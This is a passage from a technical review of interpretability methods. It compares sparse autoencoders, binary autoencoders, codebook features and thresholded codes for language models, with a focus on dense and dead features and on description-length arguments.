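| Units that receive gradient | all, most strongly near the threshold | the $k$ selected features |
| Optimiser | Adam | another, after a collapse under Adam |
| How firing is counted | "activation frequency", possibly based on burstiness | raw share of 10 million tokens |
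| Main comparison | ReLU and TopK SAEs without remedies for dead features | continuous coders with the same $k$ |
| Models | Llama 3.2-1B and 3B | SmolLM2-135M and 1.7B |
| What the coder reconstructs | the residual stream | MLP activations (SAEs) or MLP outputs from inputs (transcoders) |

The counting method could account for the whole disagreement. A binary feature that is on for 55% of tokens, like the most frequent one in the EleutherAI study, has a burstiness of −1.15 when it is on and −0.86 when it is off. If most of the other active features are rare, it would almost never be among the ten with the highest burstiness, so a rule that counts only those ten would miss it. The other burstiness rule, which counts only units in their less common state, would still show it as active on 45% of tokens.

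The choice of comparison also matters. At layer 14 of Llama 3.2-1B, the ReLU SAE's reconstruction error was about a thousandth of the TopK SAE's. An SAE with only four times as many features as dimensions is unlikely to reconstruct its input so accurately with few active features, so its sparsity penalty was probably too weak. If the frequency plots for that layer use this SAE, the long tail of dense features may reflect the weak penalty. This objection doesn't apply to layer 11, which Cho and colleagues show in their main plot, because the ReLU SAE's error there is about the same as the binary autoencoder's. The continuous coders in the EleutherAI study are a better control because they always have the same number of active features as the binary ones.

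The disagreement may also reflect a real difference between the designs. The entropy-trained autoencoder doesn't have to activate a fixed number of units on each token, so it doesn't need units that fire only to make up the number. Its covariance penalty also discourages units that are on for about half of all tokens, the kind Quirke and colleagues found. The entropy penalty is less likely to explain the difference, because it penalises each firing less as a unit fires more often.

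Which units receive gradient probably affects dead features more than dense ones. Density might also depend on whether the coder is a transcoder or an SAE, but EleutherAI compared raw firing rates only for skip-transcoders, and Cho and colleagues tested their binary design only as an autoencoder. Neither group tested its binary design on the other's models.

No published replication seems to separate these explanations. The easiest check would be to count raw firing rates in the autoencoders that Cho and colleagues have already trained. If many units are on for 10% to 90% of tokens, binary codes have dense features in both studies. If almost none are, the next step would be to train four coders on the same layer of one model, with one binary and one continuous coder using a fixed $k$, and one of each using the batch penalties. For the continuous coder, the penalties can use the on/off pattern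 of the features, with a surrogate gradient. Adding Smith and colleagues' frequency penalty to a binary coder without a fixed $k$ would then show whether the dense features disappear and how much reconstruction worsens.

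## Other discrete and compressed codes

Unlike an ordinary SAE, the binary autoencoder of Cho and colleagues has units that take only two values and a loss meant to reward short codes. Other researchers have tried short codes without binary units, and binary codes without an entropy penalty, which helps to separate the two effects. Neither binary units nor a reward for short codes is necessary for avoiding dead features, since Simon and colleagues could train TopK SAEs with real-valued activations and no dead features on every language model in their comparison.

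### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to another person. The sender transmits the decoder once, and then the active features and their strengths for each token. The description length is the number of bits this takes. Over a large dataset the cost of the decoder becomes negligible, and the cost per token is at most about

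$$\text{DL} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 M).$$

Here $\log_2 M$ bits identify one feature in a dictionary of $M$, and $B$ bits give its strength. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer the one with the shortest description. A lower L0 usually requires a larger dictionary to reach the same error, so the best choice tends to lie between the extremes. They illustrate this with GPT-2, using 7 bits per strength:

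| Code | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open SAE for layer 8 | 65 | 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 |
| The raw activations | 768 numbers | none | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
| One feature for every possible 128-token text | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, which is 7 multiplied by 1,999, but their formula adds the two numbers. With the correct total of 2,006 bits, the SAE still has the shortest description, though by a much smaller margin. The SAE also loses 7% of the variance, while they count the other two codes as lossless.

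Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes and L0 values to the same squared error, 0.0150, and compared description lengths. The SAE with the shortest description had features that resembled pen strokes. Narrower dictionaries with a higher L0 learned small spots, and wider ones with a lower L0 learned nearly whole digits.

The method also weakens one argument for binary units. Cho and colleagues use them because the entropy of real-valued activations takes a lot of compute to calculate. Ayonrinde and colleagues rounded each active feature's strength to about 5 bits, which changed the squared error by only about 0.0001. They then calculated each feature's entropy from how often it took each value, and summed the entropies. This treats the features as independent, but so does the estimate for binary units. However, Ayonrinde and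 colleagues used the entropy only to choose between finished SAEs, and left adding it to the training loss to future work.

### What dense and dead features cost

If sender and receiver know how often each feature fires, they can use shorter codes for common events. A feature that fires with probability $p$ then costs on average

$$h(p) + pB.$$

The first term is the full entropy of an on/off unit and covers whether the feature is on. The second covers its strength. With 7 bits per strength, the costs per token are:

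| Features | Total firings per token | On/off bits | Strength bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that fires on 40% of tokens | 0.4 | 0.97 | 2.80 | 3.77 |
| 200 that each fire on 0.2% | 0.4 | 4.16 | 2.80 | 6.96 |
| One dead feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dense feature takes about a hundred times as many bits to encode as a single rare one, but it fires 200 times as often, so it uses about half as many bits per firing. Minimising description length therefore favours dense features, as does the entropy penalty of Cho and colleagues. It would remove a dense feature only if other features could replace it using fewer bits.

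Replacing a dense feature with sparse binary units often takes more bits. In the earlier example of a quantity with eight equally likely levels, one real-valued feature that is on at seven of the levels takes 3 bits to encode. Eight binary units, one for each level, take 4.35 bits, although each fires on only 12.5% of tokens.

A toy model from Ayonrinde and colleagues gives a similar result for features that are either on or off. Suppose concepts A and B are independent and each is present on 40% of tokens. The dictionary could have one feature for each concept, or three features that never fire together, for A alone, B alone, and both.

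| Dictionary | Firing rates | L0 | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | 40%, 40% | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| Three features | 24%, 24%, 16% | 0.64 | 2.22 |

Minimising L0 favours the three less frequent features, while minimising description length favours the two denser ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider the shorter description more intuitive here because the third feature adds no new concept. When the concepts are strongly correlated, minimising description length favours the three features instead. If A and B were present together on 36% of tokens, the three features would need only 1.43 bits.

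Dead features add no bits to the description length under the entropy formula. Under the simpler formula, they add a few by making the dictionary larger. If half of the 25,000 features in the GPT-2 SAE were dead, removing them would save one bit per active feature, or 65 of the 1,405 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues noticed that description length seemed to start rising as they widened the dictionary, at about the size where dead features became more common, but they did not test this systematically. Description length might therefore help researchers choose a less wasteful dictionary size, but it penalizes dead features too weakly to do much to revive them.

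A shorter code isn't necessarily easier to interpret. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) measures code length by L0 and shows, under simplifying assumptions, that if the best SAE at a given L0 mixes concepts, an SAE with one concept per feature needs a higher L0 to reconstruct equally well. Mixing is more worthwhile when concepts often occur together. The theory doesn't directly address dense or dead features, because L0 doesn't depend on how firings are distributed across features.

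### Codebooks trained inside the model

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, built discrete codes into the language model itself. A codebook is a set of vectors called codes, usually 10,000 of them. It replaces an activation vector with the sum of the $k$ codes that point in the most similar directions. Each code is either added at full strength or left out, so this too is a binary code, but its loss has no entropy or covariance penalty. Tamkin and colleagues finetuned the whole model to predict text through these codebooks, with an extra loss that keeps the selected codes close to the original activation.

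The codebooks limit information severely. Eight codes from a codebook of 10,000 can carry at most 91 bits, and 100 codes at most 804. The cost in accuracy depends on the model and on where the codebooks are:

| Codebooks | Next-word accuracy, 1-layer model of children's stories | Next-word accuracy, 410-million-parameter model of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None (finetuned model) | 59.3% | 50.5% |
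| Attention heads, $k = 8$ | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| Attention heads, $k = 64$ | not reported | 48.4% |
| MLPs, $k = 100$ | 59.5% | 42.5% |
| MLPs split into 16 parts, $k = 64$ | not reported | 48.5% |

With eight codes per attention head, the larger model was about as accurate as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. But finetuning had adapted the model to its codebooks. When Tamkin and colleagues instead froze the model and trained the codebooks only to reconstruct its activations, as with an SAE, accuracy fell to 28%. The codes therefore describe an altered model, and finetuning may have changed or removed dense signals in the original.

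Tamkin and colleagues counted dead codes in a four-layer transformer trained on sequences of digits from a simulated machine with 100 states. The transformer had 20 codebooks of 10,000 codes each, with one code active per codebook on each token. Over 1.3 million tokens, between 11 and 3,071 codes in each codebook fired, and 93% of all codes were dead. Only selected codes receive gradient, so a code that is never selected gets none, like a dead feature in a TopK SAE.

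Many of these codes may have been unnecessary. The codebook with only 11 active codes is in the first MLP layer, where codes respond to individual tokens, and the sequences contain only ten different digits. Each token activates one of the 11 codes, so a code fires on 9% of tokens on average. Some of the 11 are probably dense by the usual cutoff, even though "fires on the digit 4" would be a clear explanation.

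Models that started with a smaller codebook were less accurate than models that started with more codes than they needed. Codes that end up dead may therefore help earlier in training, and a codebook with fewer dead codes isn't always better.

The model of children's stories also had a few codes that fired extremely often and many that hardly fired at all. Tamkin and colleagues compare this pattern to word frequencies in ordinary language. They don't count how many codes fire above a fixed rate, so this is weaker evidence about dense features than the count of dead codes is about dead ones. Still, the codebook results suggest that neither on/off activations nor a small bit budget prevents dense or dead features.

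Some codes that fire often within one text have a clear meaning. Tamkin and colleagues looked for topic codes among those that fire on more than half of a text's tokens, and kept the ones that seemed to follow a topic. Turning on the football codes in the Wikipedia model raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. Topic codes may be rare across the whole dataset, but like the context-binding features of Sun and colleagues, they fire over long stretches of text.

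### Rounding a finished SAE

Researchers can also make a code discrete after training by setting every activation above a threshold $\theta$ to one and the rest to zero. At $\theta = 0$, firing rates don't change, so the same features are dense and dead as before. A higher threshold can only lower firing rates, so it can make a dense feature sparse or a live feature dead, but it can't revive a dead one.

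Which features it affects depends on their strength as well as their frequency. Suppose that activations, when a feature fires, follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$. A threshold of 1 then multiplies the firing rate by $e^{-1/m}$:

| Firing rate before | Mean strength | Firing rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.5 | 5.4% |
| 40% | 20 | 38% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | about 1 in 220 million tokens |

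The threshold brings the first feature below the usual cutoff for density, hardly changes the second, and makes the third look dead in a sample of 10 million tokens. A separate threshold for each feature, such as a fixed share of its maximum activation, would avoid this dependence on scale but would still discard the weaker firings, including any that carried information.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested how much useful information remains after thresholding. They took trained SAEs for Gemma 2, summed each feature's activations over a whole text, and set the feature to 1 if the sum exceeded 1. They then gave these binary values to a simple classifier for tasks such as detecting toxic text or attempts to bypass a model's safety training.

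Making the features binary preserved most of the useful information. In the main comparison, the binary features did better than word counts and a classifier trained directly on the model's activations. They did about as well as the best versions that kept only the strongest features on each token. The advantage over the model's activations was not consistent. For toxicity detection in several languages, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAE features had an F1 score of 0.794, compared with 0.792 for the activations.

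These scores are weak evidence about density, because summing activations over a text changes what counts as an active feature. In a text of 100 tokens, a feature that fires independently on 0.2% of tokens has an 18% chance of firing at least once, and one that fires on 10% of tokens is almost certain to. If the denser feature's activations are strong enough for their sum to pass the threshold, its binary value is the same for nearly every text, and the classifier can learn almost nothing from it. A classifier can therefore do well even if the SAE has many dense features.

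In a separate experiment with images, Gallifant and colleagues removed overly common features by hand, excluding any that occurred more than 1,000 times in a dataset of 10,000 images (100 for each of 100 labels). If they counted each feature once per image, this is the same 10% cutoff that Sun and colleagues use for tokens.

Rounding activations to several levels instead of two, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did, keeps more information about how strongly each feature fires. It doesn't address dense or dead features either, because firing rates stay the same unless the rounding turns some weak activations into zeros.

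Rounding after training can help explain where the dense features in binary coders come from. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), the continuous transcoder had no dense features, so rounding its positive activations to one after training would give a binary code with none either. The dense features in the binary transcoder must therefore have developed because it was trained to reconstruct the output from binary values.

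The rounded code would reconstruct poorly at first, because its decoder was trained on activations of different strengths. Researchers could then retrain only the decoder, which would leave every firing rate unchanged. Comparing the result with the fully trained binary transcoder would show how much the dense features contribute to reconstruction.
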